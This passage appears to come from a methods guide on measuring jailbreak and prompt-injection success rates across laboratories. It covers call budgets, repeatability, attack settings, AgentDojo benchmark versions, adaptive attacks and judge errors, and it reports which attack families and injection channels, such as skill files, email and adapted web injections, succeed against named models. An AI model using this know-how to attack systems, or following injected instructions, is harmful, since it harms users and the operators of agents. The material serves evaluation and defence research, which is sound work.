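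The shortcut does worst when K is much larger than n. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the shortcut's predictions differed from the measured rates by 12.0 percentage points on average. One cause is that the shortcut treats a goal with no success in 100 attempts as impossible. A goal with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt will show no success in 100 attempts about 61% of the time, but will almost certainly succeed within 1,000.

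Feng and colleagues' own method assumes that the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It estimates the curve's shape from the number of successes on each goal, and its predictions were off by 1.7 points on average. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by one of the judges, the true rate was 92.6%. The shortcut predicted 77.2%, and their method predicted 89.4%.

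The prediction depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and researchers disagree about which shape is right. In Feng and colleagues' model, the share of goals still unreached eventually falls as a power of the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes an exception: the success rate for Llama 3 8B approached 100% faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the sampling budget, so there were no very hard goals to slow the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law and assumes a different distribution across prompts. For a comparison between laboratories, it is better to stop the curve at the largest number of attempts they made and to report any extension separately as a prediction.

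### Compare at an equal number of calls

Many automated attacks use the model's earlier responses to write the next prompt. Their attempts are not independent, so the formulas above do not apply, and the laboratory has to run the attack to its full budget. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting such attacks on the same scale as simple repetition by giving every attack the same maximum number of calls, B, to the target model. ASR@B is the share of goals reached within B calls.

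Every response that the target generates counts as one call, including refusals, blocked responses and any responses used to prepare the attack. Ten responses returned in one batch count as ten calls. The laboratory stops testing a goal at the first success or when the calls run out. It records calls to the attacker's own model separately.

A study by He and colleagues tested 11 attacks on five models, using 200 HarmBench requests and a budget of 100 calls per goal. On Llama 3.1 8B, the tree-search attack TAP reached 60.5% of the goals within five calls, while Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the text of the request, reached 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where random text changes started behind a trained attack model but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Researchers could therefore truthfully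 report either attack in each pair as the stronger one by choosing the budget.

The same data show why an equal budget is not enough to rank models. The table gives the percentage of goals that three of the attacks reached within 100 calls. ReNeLLM has another model rewrite the request, then places the result inside an innocent-looking task.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o |
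|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| Best-of-N | 96.0 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 71.0 | 54.5 |
| TAP | 91.5 | 94.5 | 58.0 | 22.5 | 85.0 |

GPT-4o was the most resistant of the five models to Best-of-N, but gpt-oss-120b resisted TAP far better than GPT-4o did. The laboratories therefore need to use the same attack as well as the same budget. ReNeLLM hardly separates the models at 100 calls because it succeeds on nearly every goal against all of them. A smaller budget would separate them better, since ReNeLLM's average number of calls per goal ranged from 2.5 on Llama 3.1 8B to 7.1 on gpt-oss-120b.

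Calls are an incomplete measure of effort. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting calls leaves out the length of the text, the price and the work of writing templates by hand, and that the protocol does not yet cover conversations of several turns. ReNeLLM also makes few calls to the target but many to the attacker's own model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring the budget in computation, and reports that the computation needed to break a single model varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. A rate at a fixed number of calls would hide that difference. But outsiders usually cannot find out how much computation a closed model uses, while they can always count its responses. Calls are therefore the more practical common scale for tests that include closed models, with the attacker's other effort and expenses listed beside them.

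### Test whether a success can be repeated

A best-of-K rate counts a goal as reached even if the successful prompt would fail the next time. Against model X, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds on 87% of goals, but a successful prompt works again only 2% of the time. Someone who wants to publish a jailbreak or build it into a tool needs a prompt that keeps working.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, propose a stricter measure called CAS-eval, which counts a jailbreak prompt as successful only if all k evaluations return a verdict of "harmful". They tested four attacks on five open models with two versions of the judge model Llama Guard. Their summary reports that the ASR drops by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt has to succeed more than once. In the main results, raising the requirement from one verdict to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. The rate for PAIR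 fell from 96% to 80%, but the attacks' ranking did not change.

Monteuuis and colleagues attribute these drops entirely to the judge's inconsistency, because the drops disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0 so that it gave the same verdict every time. The experiment therefore mainly measures how often a judge's verdict changes when repeated, and the drops do not show that the jailbreaks were unreliable. The size of the drops is also uncertain, because the paper describes an evaluation set of ten prompts in one place but assumes 1,000 in its formula for confidence intervals.

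To find out whether an exploit works reliably, the laboratory has to draw a new response for each attempt. Monteuuis and colleagues give the formula for this rate in an appendix. A prompt that succeeds with probability p succeeds in all k attempts with probability p^k, and the rate is the average of p^k over the prompts. The all-of-ten rate is practically zero for model X and 2% for model Y, so Y is more vulnerable by this measure, although X is far more vulnerable by the best-of-100 rate.

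A protocol must state what changes between attempts: the prompt, the response to a fixed prompt, or only the verdict on a fixed response. Judging the same response again gives information about the judge and should never count as another attack attempt. A laboratory that first searches for prompts that work should also generate new responses to the prompts it selects, because their initial success may have been luck.

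### Choose the rate that answers the question

| Question | Suitable rate | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a user who tries once succeed? | One-shot | 2% | 2% |
| How many goals can a persistent attacker reach? | Best-of-K, here with K = 100 | 87% | 2% |
| For how many goals does a prompt work every time? | All-of-k on new responses, here with k = 10 | About 0% | 2% |

The one-shot rate also predicts the total number of successes when many people try once each. A million single attempts, spread evenly over the goals, would produce about 20,000 successes against either model. Similarly, if 1,000 AI agents read a public web page with a hidden instruction and each has a 0.2% chance of following it, an average of two will follow it. That average matters to an attacker who wants to divert as many agents as possible. If the attacker needs only one agent, the relevant figure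 is the chance of at least one success, which is about 86% if the agents' responses are independent.

Most readers of a comparison do not know which kind of attacker they will face, so one number will seldom be enough. We propose reporting the success rate as a curve against the number of calls, for example at 1, 10 and 100 calls, and adding the all-of-k rate if dependable exploits are a concern. If two models' curves cross, the laboratory should report the number of calls at which they cross and not name an overall winner.

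Each curve needs a second one for repeated, unmodified requests, with the same goals, budget, model settings and judge. The gap between the two curves is how much the attack adds to simply repeating the request. If they meet at 100 calls, the attack saves effort but gives no advantage to someone willing to ask 100 times. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this comparison for new jailbreaks, and suggest Best-of-N as a harder baseline. In He and colleagues' tests, Best-of-N reached 81.3% of goals on average within 100 calls, outperforming six of the seven attacks that use an attacker model.

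Repeating plain requests is informative only if the responses can vary, so the laboratory should use the temperature at which people normally run the model. A temperature of 0 suppresses most of the variation but may not remove it. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two hosted models at temperature 0. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

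For prompt injection, the equivalent of an unmodified request would be the injected objective written into the document with no attempt to disguise it or make it persuasive. The laboratory could also run each task without an injection to check whether the agent sometimes does what the attacker wants by mistake, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The judge would otherwise count such a mistake as a successful attack.

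## Specify the attack procedure for jailbreaks and prompt injection

A definition of the attack success rate restricts what attackers may know and what resources they may use. For a second laboratory to repeat the test, the protocol must also state how to run the attack, because the same attack can be run in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues ran PAIR as three parallel searches of up to three rounds each, with the model Vicuna-13B rewriting the requests. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal ran PAIR as a single search, with Llama 3.1 8B rewriting the requests.

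### What to record about the attack

The record starts with the version of the attack code and all its settings, including the defaults, because changing them can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request at first beat DeepInception, which places the request in a fictional story, by 32 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues then limited both attacks to five responses per goal. This gave DeepInception four extra responses and cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one. The rewording attack then trailed DeepInception by 50 points. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the response limit from that of losing four searches.

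Attacks that run over a whole conversation also need rules for retrying, restarting and stopping. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five such attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. In one run, each attack kept the settings from its original paper, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the other, all five were limited to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. The table gives their success rates against GPT-5.

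| Attack | Original settings | Common limits |
|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% |

Each attack in the table also used its own judge. When Zhang and colleagues applied the common limits and counted only successes that three judges agreed on, XTeaming ranked first and Crescendo second.

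In these attacks, a judge scores the responses during the conversation, and the scores determine whether the attack continues, retries or stops. The protocol should therefore name both the judge inside the attack and the judge that decides the final result, even if they are the same model. A lenient judge inside the attack can stop the attack at a response that the final judge rejects.

The choice of helper model to write the prompts also matters. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) compared helper models by their average success across targets and found that success correlated most strongly with scores on the social science parts of a multiple-choice exam, and less with those on science and engineering. This correlation does not establish a cause, but it suggests that a laboratory cannot substitute another helper just because it is equally good at, say, programming.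 An open model that every laboratory can download is the safest choice, because a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three common levels of access to the target: attackers can see the model's internals, the probabilities of its possible outputs, or only the finished text. A comparison that includes closed models usually has to limit attackers to the finished text for every model. The protocol should also state what the attacker knows about the target's safeguards. One automated attack against a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

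The last item to specify is the model used to develop the attack. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on the weaker DeepSeek-R1. The public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* showed the same asymmetry. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5.

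The problem remains even when attacks are collected from many models. The competition's organisers built a set of 2,679 successful attacks, with up to nine per model and scenario, so vulnerable models supplied more of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the competition, but on the collected set its attack success rate was 45%, below Qwen3 VL 235B at 53% and Nova 1 Premier at 51%.

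For a fair comparison, testers can develop the attack either on a model outside the test or on every tested model with equal effort. The first option takes less work, but the outside model may resemble one of the tested models more than the others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns readers to treat its comparisons with caution because Gray Swan had trained the automated attacker, Shade, against Claude models.

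### Report the configurations together

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argue that researchers should publish the results of every configuration they try. They ran PAIR in nine configurations, combining three sets of instructions for the rewriter with one, two or three rounds. They ran "bijection learning", which teaches the target a made-up code, in 36 configurations. All tests used the same 100 HarmBench requests and the same judge.

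Maple and colleagues summarise the results with two new measures. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) is (best rate − mean rate) / best rate. It is 0 if all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 if the best rate is far above the mean. Union coverage is the share of goals that at least one configuration reaches.

| Attack and target | Best | Mean | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
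| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Maple and colleagues accept that the best configuration's success rate is useful, but they point out that an attacker can try several configurations in turn instead of using only the best one. A defender who looks only at the 17% for Llama 3.1 8B would miss the other goals that make up the 43%.

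There is a good case for publishing all configurations, but both summary measures need careful reading because union coverage gives the attacker one try per configuration, while the best rate gives only one try in total. On Mistral, the three sets of instructions reached 53%, 55% and 69% of goals after three rounds. If all goals were equally vulnerable, three independent tries at those rates would reach about 93% of them, and the measured union was 88%. The results therefore do not show that different instructions work on different goals. To test that, a laboratory would have to run the best configuration three times and compare its combined coverage with the union.

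The mean, and with it the VSM, depends on which configurations the researchers chose to include. In 15 of its 36 configurations, bijection learning never succeeded on Mistral. Without those 15, the mean would be 27% and the VSM 0.66. On all three targets, the highest success rate came from a setting in which the code left all 26 letters unchanged, so it disguised nothing. Some of those successes may be requests the model would have answered anyway.

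The organiser of an interlaboratory test could fix the list of configurations and their weights in advance, and have every laboratory run the whole list with the same number of attempts. If the laboratories publish the result for each goal under each configuration, readers can calculate the best rate, the mean and the union. The evidence so far covers two attacks on small open models, so the spread for large current models is unknown.

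### Describe the whole task in a prompt injection test

A prompt injection test has more parts than a jailbreak test. The agent has a task from its user and a set of tools, and the injected text arrives through one of the tools. Researchers at ETH Zurich introduced AgentDojo in 2024, and many later tests followed its design. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the original version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. Each case pairs a user task, such as adding a calendar event, with an attacker's goal, such as stealing credit card data.

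Besides the ASR, AgentDojo produces two rates for the user's own task, which Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, define as follows:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share that it completes when the injected text is present.

Utility under attack and the ASR need not add up to 100%, as *SecOPD* (2026) points out. An agent can book the user's hotel and also forward the user's files, or do neither.

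An ASR without the utility rates can make a useless agent look secure. On one test of customer service tasks, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that an injection detector cut GPT-4o's ASR from 56.1% to 0%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 51.7% to 6.9%. Weak models cause a similar problem. *AutoDojo* (2026) leaves out AgentDojo's office tasks because the long documents stopped its agents from completing any task, whether the user's or the attacker's.

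Two checks would help distinguish resistance from lack of ability. The laboratory could compare models only on user tasks that all of them complete without an injection, although this favours easy tasks. It could also have the user directly request the attacker's goal, to check that the agent can achieve it.

Where the injected text is placed has a large effect on attack success. *ClawSafety* (2026) reports average success rates in the agent program OpenClaw of 69.4% for text in a skill file (instructions that extend what the agent can do), 60.5% for email and 38.4% for web pages. In another program, Nanobot, email was more effective than skill files against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the overall success rate against that model was 48.6%, compared with 40.0% in OpenClaw. The text's position in the sequence of tool calls can also matter, and *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling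 ReAct Agents* (2026) treats it as a separate variable.

The software around the model can also determine whether the agent notices an attack. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), the same model, working on an identical code repository, detected the attack in all ten runs in Claude Code but in nine of 30 in Copilot CLI. With a variant of the attack, Copilot CLI did better. A protocol therefore has to fix the program and its version, and a result from one program is weak evidence about another.

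An organiser can remove some of this variation by recording an agent's work up to the point where it reads the injected text, then having every model continue from that recording. Gray Swan did this with 85 recorded runs for the *Beam Model Technical Report*. But some models might never have reached that point by themselves, and the report warns that continuing another model's run can produce unexpected behaviour.

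### Use a repaired version of the benchmark

Since 2024, several groups have revised AgentDojo or built successors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, corrected faults in AgentDojo's scenarios and added more serious attacker goals, including running a malicious program, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes the changes. The code is public as *AgentDojo-Inspect*, under CAISI's former name, the U.S. AI Safety Institute. AgentDojo's maintainers later adopted most of the corrections, and version 1.2.1 has 949 cases. Because versions differ, two laboratories that both report "AgentDojo" may have run different tests.

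Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that some injections overwrote information the user's task required, such as the amount of a bill, so no agent could have completed the task. In another case, the scoring program required exactly one new message in an inbox, so an agent that sent the right message and then a second one failed the task. After the repairs, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

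A fault in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, had a larger effect. Its program added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, GPT-4o's ASR fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

Newer benchmarks also change the tasks and attacks. According to *PI-Hunter* (2026), AgentDyn extends AgentDojo with 60 open-ended user tasks and 560 injection cases. *AutoDojo* replaces fixed injections with ones that a model writes after analysing why earlier attempts failed. This responds to a common criticism, also made in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), that existing benchmarks rely on ready-made attack templates.

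### A fixed attack may be too weak

Fixed attacks are attractive for interlaboratory tests because laboratories can repeat them exactly. The main objection is that real attackers change their approach when it fails, so a low success rate for a fixed attack may be weak evidence that a model is secure.

CAISI tested this on an agent built with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks, then ran them on the remaining ones. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so they did not depend on the details of the office tasks.

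Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack that seemed most likely to work, adapted it and gave it a large computing budget. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. On AgentDojo, the success rate against two defences that alter the agent's prompt rose from as low as 1% to above 95%, and the rate against a model trained to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four detectors let 71% of attacks through.

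These results are strong evidence against relying on fixed attacks to show that a defence works. They can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested different defences with different benchmarks and attacks. They also don't show whether fixed attacks might still rank models correctly.

A later experiment suggests that they may not. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from live websites and tried them on agents in 1,024 browsing tasks. If the original injection failed, AI models revised it in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in total. The last column below shows the upper limit on the success rate of 64 independent attempts without revision, calculated from the original rates.

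| Model | Original injection | Adapted injection | Limit for repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 31% |

Kimi K2 looked more secure than Claude Sonnet 5 against the original injections, but it was the least secure of the seven models against adapted ones, and Sonnet 5 was the most secure. Repetition alone cannot explain the rise in attack success for Kimi K2, Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. It could in principle explain the rise for Sonnet 5, so the experiment does not show how much adaptation helped against that model. The original rates are imprecise, since 0.59% of 1,024 tasks is only six successes.

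Adapted injections also succeeded more often against Sonnet 5 when the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer (40.6% of tasks) than when the agent had to change something in an application (7.9%).

### Report the fixed and adaptive rates separately

One reply to the objection is to treat the two rates as different measurands and report both. The fixed rate helps check whether laboratories have set up the test the same way. If they send identical text to the same model under the same settings, their rates should differ only by chance. The adaptive rate is closer to what most readers want to know, but it varies more because each search can take a different course.

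CAISI's design suggests a third rate between the two. One team uses some of the tasks to adapt the attack to a model, then freezes it, and all laboratories run the frozen version on the remaining tasks. Differences between their results then come from running the test, not from searching for an attack. Laboratories need to collect new responses to the frozen attacks, as with any prompts selected because they worked once. When the competition's organisers reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models.

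Even so, readers may quote whichever rate is lower. Putting both rates in the same table, with the adaptive rate first, would make this harder.

### Standardise the attacker

Another reply is to let attackers adapt but give them all the same resources. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a study from OpenAI, comes close to this with human attackers. It recruited 127 remote workers in the United States, assigned each one ten combinations of system and task type, and offered bounties.

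| System | Tasks broken | Successes per attempt | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% | 33 |
| The same model after security training | 11.7% | 0.4% | 52 |
| The trained model with an output monitor | 7.1% | 0.2% | 43 |

The workers made more attempts against the two stronger systems, presumably in part because people stop once they succeed. The order of the systems is clear anyway, since attacks succeeded most often against the system that received the fewest attempts. If the rates had been closer, the unequal effort would have made them hard to interpret. A protocol could limit the number of attempts and hours, give all attackers the same pay and briefing, and require them to pass an entrance test.

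Even then, a few people can determine the result. The prompt injection competition had 464 participants. Five groups of attacks worked across several scenarios with only small changes, and four of those groups each came from a single person. If one of these people had not taken part, some success rates might have been noticeably lower. The organisers hid the models' names and varied the order in which participants saw the models. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and the success rate was not clearly related to the number of attackers.

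Automated attackers are easier to standardise than human ones, because laboratories can share the code and helper models. In 2025 they were not yet a full substitute for people. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human attackers together succeeded in all of them. But that compares one program with a competition of over 500 people. OpenAI's GPT-Red has since done far better than human attackers on one set of scenarios. Laboratories would need to replace a standard attacker regularly, and each replacement would start a new series of results.

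### Estimate skill as a laboratory effect

If skill cannot be made equal, the study can try to measure it. In the simplest model, the rate that team i gets on model j is

rate = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall average, aᵢ the team's skill, bⱼ the model's vulnerability and cᵢⱼ an interaction, meaning that a team is unusually good or bad against that particular model. Suppose team A gets 30% on one model and 20% on another, and team B gets 15% and 5%. The teams differ in skill but agree that the first model's rate is 10 points higher. If B had got 15% and 18%, the teams would disagree about which model is more secure.

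*Peer Pressure* (2026) measured the attacker, defender and interaction effects for AI attackers and defenders that had trained against each other on code security. Saved versions of the attackers played saved versions of the defenders, with 120 attempts per pair. The choice of attacker changed the average success rate by up to 33 points and the choice of defender by up to 31, so the attacker's skill affected the results about as much as the defender's resistance, which the attacks were meant to measure. The variance of the interaction was six times what chance would produce with that many attempts. At a success rate of 20%, this means a single pair's result typically differs by 8 or 9 points from what the attacker's and defender's averages predict.

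Human teams and commercial models may behave differently, but if the interaction between team and model is anywhere near as large, a single team cannot rank models reliably, however many attempts it makes. Several teams would each have to attack every model, because when a team tests only one model, its skill cannot be separated from that model's weakness.

Each team should also attack a model with a known weakness, as a positive control. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains that without a control, a low attack success rate could mean either that the model is secure or that the attack procedure would have missed a weakness. However, if the tested model behaves differently when it recognises a test and the control model does not, success on the control will overstate what the team could have found in the tested model.

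## Measure the errors of the judge that decides success

A laboratory can measure a judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with those of people who carefully apply the written definition of success. Two rates describe the errors of a yes-or-no judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes.

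### How judge errors change a rate

Let a be the true share of successes. The judge marks a fraction TPR of them, which adds TPR × a to the observed rate. The other responses, a share of 1 − a, are failures, and the judge marks a fraction FPR of them by mistake. On average, therefore,

observed rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make them look different. In their example, half of the attacks on each model really succeed, and the judge gives the right verdict on 80% of responses from both. The expected ASR is 0.46 for one model and 0.60 for the other. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second.

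The example is hypothetical, but the paper also cites real cases of uneven errors. Two judges, one based on GPT-4, often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for compliance but rarely made that mistake with other models. There is also evidence that AI judges favour their own output.

Solving the equation for a gives a correction:

a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper cited in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that it requires a judge that does better than guessing, meaning that TPR is above FPR. If the two rates are close, the denominator is small and the estimate becomes unstable.

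In the example, the correction returns 0.5 for both models, but only if the laboratory uses each model's own error rates. If it used the averages, 0.83 and 0.23, for both models, the corrected rates would be 0.38 and 0.62, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23. Correcting with shared error rates can be worse than not correcting. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration for several models assumes the judge errs in the same way on all of them.

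False positives matter most for secure models. If a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% scores two models with true attack success rates of 1% and 4%, the observed rates will be about 5.9% and 8.4%. The models are still ranked correctly, but the ratio between their rates falls from 4 to about 1.4.

An insensitive judge causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of AI agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If a judge catches 20% of successful attacks and raises no false alarms, an observed success rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%. With such a judge, an observed rate near zero is weak evidence of security.

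The same paper warns that the error rates must refer to the same unit as the observed rate. Error rates measured on single responses therefore cannot be used directly to correct a best-of-K rate, because false positives accumulate over the K responses. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% per response and independent errors would count 39.5% of goals as reached after 50 responses, and 63% after 100, even if no response was a success.

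### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oldenburg, published a study in October 2026 that shows how far the choice of judge can move a rate. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the results in three ways:

- The keyword rule counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals.
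- The classifier is a small model that Huang and colleagues released with their 2023 attack. It gives each response a risk score, and a score above 0.5 is a success.
- The rubric judge is the model Qwen3-30B, following published instructions called StrongREJECT. It decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero. By the published formula, any other response needs ratings that add up to at least 7 to count as a success.

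The table gives the percentage of the 150 combinations of request and model that each judge counted as successes.

| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
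| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Harmful examples placed before the request | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

The keyword rule and the classifier ranked attacks that used low-resource languages, which have little text for models to learn from, first, but the rubric judge ranked them last. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such responses contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help the attacker.

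No judge was consistently stricter than the others. The classifier found no successes for DeepInception, while the rubric judge found 56. The keyword rule did not always give the highest count. For persuasion attacks on Vicuna, it counted 46 of the 50 requests as successes, while the rubric judge counted all 50. Some responses may have included a refusal phrase but helped anyway, or the rubric judge may have been wrong.

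The ranking of models was more stable. Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna was the most vulnerable model and Llama 2 the least under all three judges. The gap between them varied, with Vicuna's attack success rate 1.9 times Llama 2's by the keyword rule and 4.7 times by the rubric judge. For single attacks, the ranking could also change with the judge. With PAIR, Llama 2 had the highest rate of the three models by the classifier (60%) and the lowest by the rubric judge (8%).

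The budget and search also affected the results. The rubric judge scored both versions, so the reversal between DeepInception and the rewording attack, described earlier, came from the change of budget and search.

In a separate experiment, the team sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times. The keyword rule counted at least one response as a success for 100% of the requests, the classifier for 80% and the rubric judge for 50%. With one response per request, all three judges had given 0%, so comparing them only on single responses would have shown no disagreement. One of the researchers read the responses and put the share at about 42%, but this was an informal check without a written criterion. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

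The study's results don't show which judge was right, because nobody checked the rubric judge against human labels, and the model used for it, Qwen3-30B, had also helped to build the persuasion and PAIR attacks. Part of the 93-point gap for translated requests comes from a difference in definition, since the keyword rule counts any response without a refusal as a success. The judges may also have assessed different text. When an attack produced several responses, the keyword rule counted a success if any one of them passed, the classifier assessed one that another model had chosen, and the rubric judge's highest score was used. The results come from a single run on three small models.

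### The same responses scored again

Rescoring stored responses ensures that each judge sees the same text. In *Escaping Alignment*, Marco Biroli had two judges score the same 12 million responses from one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Granite Guardian, a model built to detect harmful content, marked 4.4% of the responses as successes, while a classifier released with HarmBench marked 0.3%. Only 0.12% were marked as successes by both judges.

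Biroli then took 500 responses from a further run of four million by the same model and labelled them by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, leaving out 37 that were unclear. The last column, which is not in the paper, scales these labels up to the whole run.

| Marked as a success by | Responses | Harmful, of those labelled | Implied harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 5,092 | 84 of 96 | 4,500 |
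| Granite only | 169,052 | 13 of 187 | 20,400 |
| HarmBench classifier only | 6,118 | 61 of 84 | 4,400 |
| Neither | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 | 119,400 |

(The Granite-only figure combines two groups of requests that Biroli sampled separately.)

The estimated total is about 149,000 harmful responses, or 3.7%. Granite's rate of 4.4% is much closer to this than the HarmBench classifier's 0.3%, even though only 14% of the responses Granite marked as harmful were harmful, compared with 79% for the classifier. Granite's rate is close only because its many false alarms roughly balance the many harmful responses it missed.

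The estimate of 3.7% is weak. Four fifths of it comes from three harmful responses among the 96 that neither judge had marked. The 95% interval for that group, about 1% to 9%, would put the overall rate between 2% and 9%. Biroli also counted partial and degraded help as harmful, which a stricter criterion might not. An audit that checks only the responses a judge has marked can measure false alarms but not missed successes, which are among the unmarked responses, the largest group.

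*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a guard model, which screens conversations for harmful content or intent, with a completion judge, which checks whether the response carried out the request. Across 310,000 responses in 31 test conditions, the two agreed on 87.6% of verdicts, but their median Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.41. The guard model gave the higher attack success rate in 26 of the 31 conditions.

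The guard model was especially error-prone on encoded attacks, which hide the request inside something like a piece of code. It can flag a response that repeats the hidden request without fulfilling it. The researchers report that this inflated the success rate by 41% to 68% relative to the completion judge's, although some of their conditions fall outside that range. In one condition, the success rate was 32.6% with the completion judge and 54.8% with the guard model.

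Repeated attempts enlarged some of these disagreements. When Gemma 2 9B ran behind a defence that paraphrases prompts, the completion judge counted 1.9% of responses to an attack using random text changes as successes, while the guard model counted 18.2%. Within 100 attempts, the attack reached 41% of goals according to the completion judge and 99% according to the guard model.

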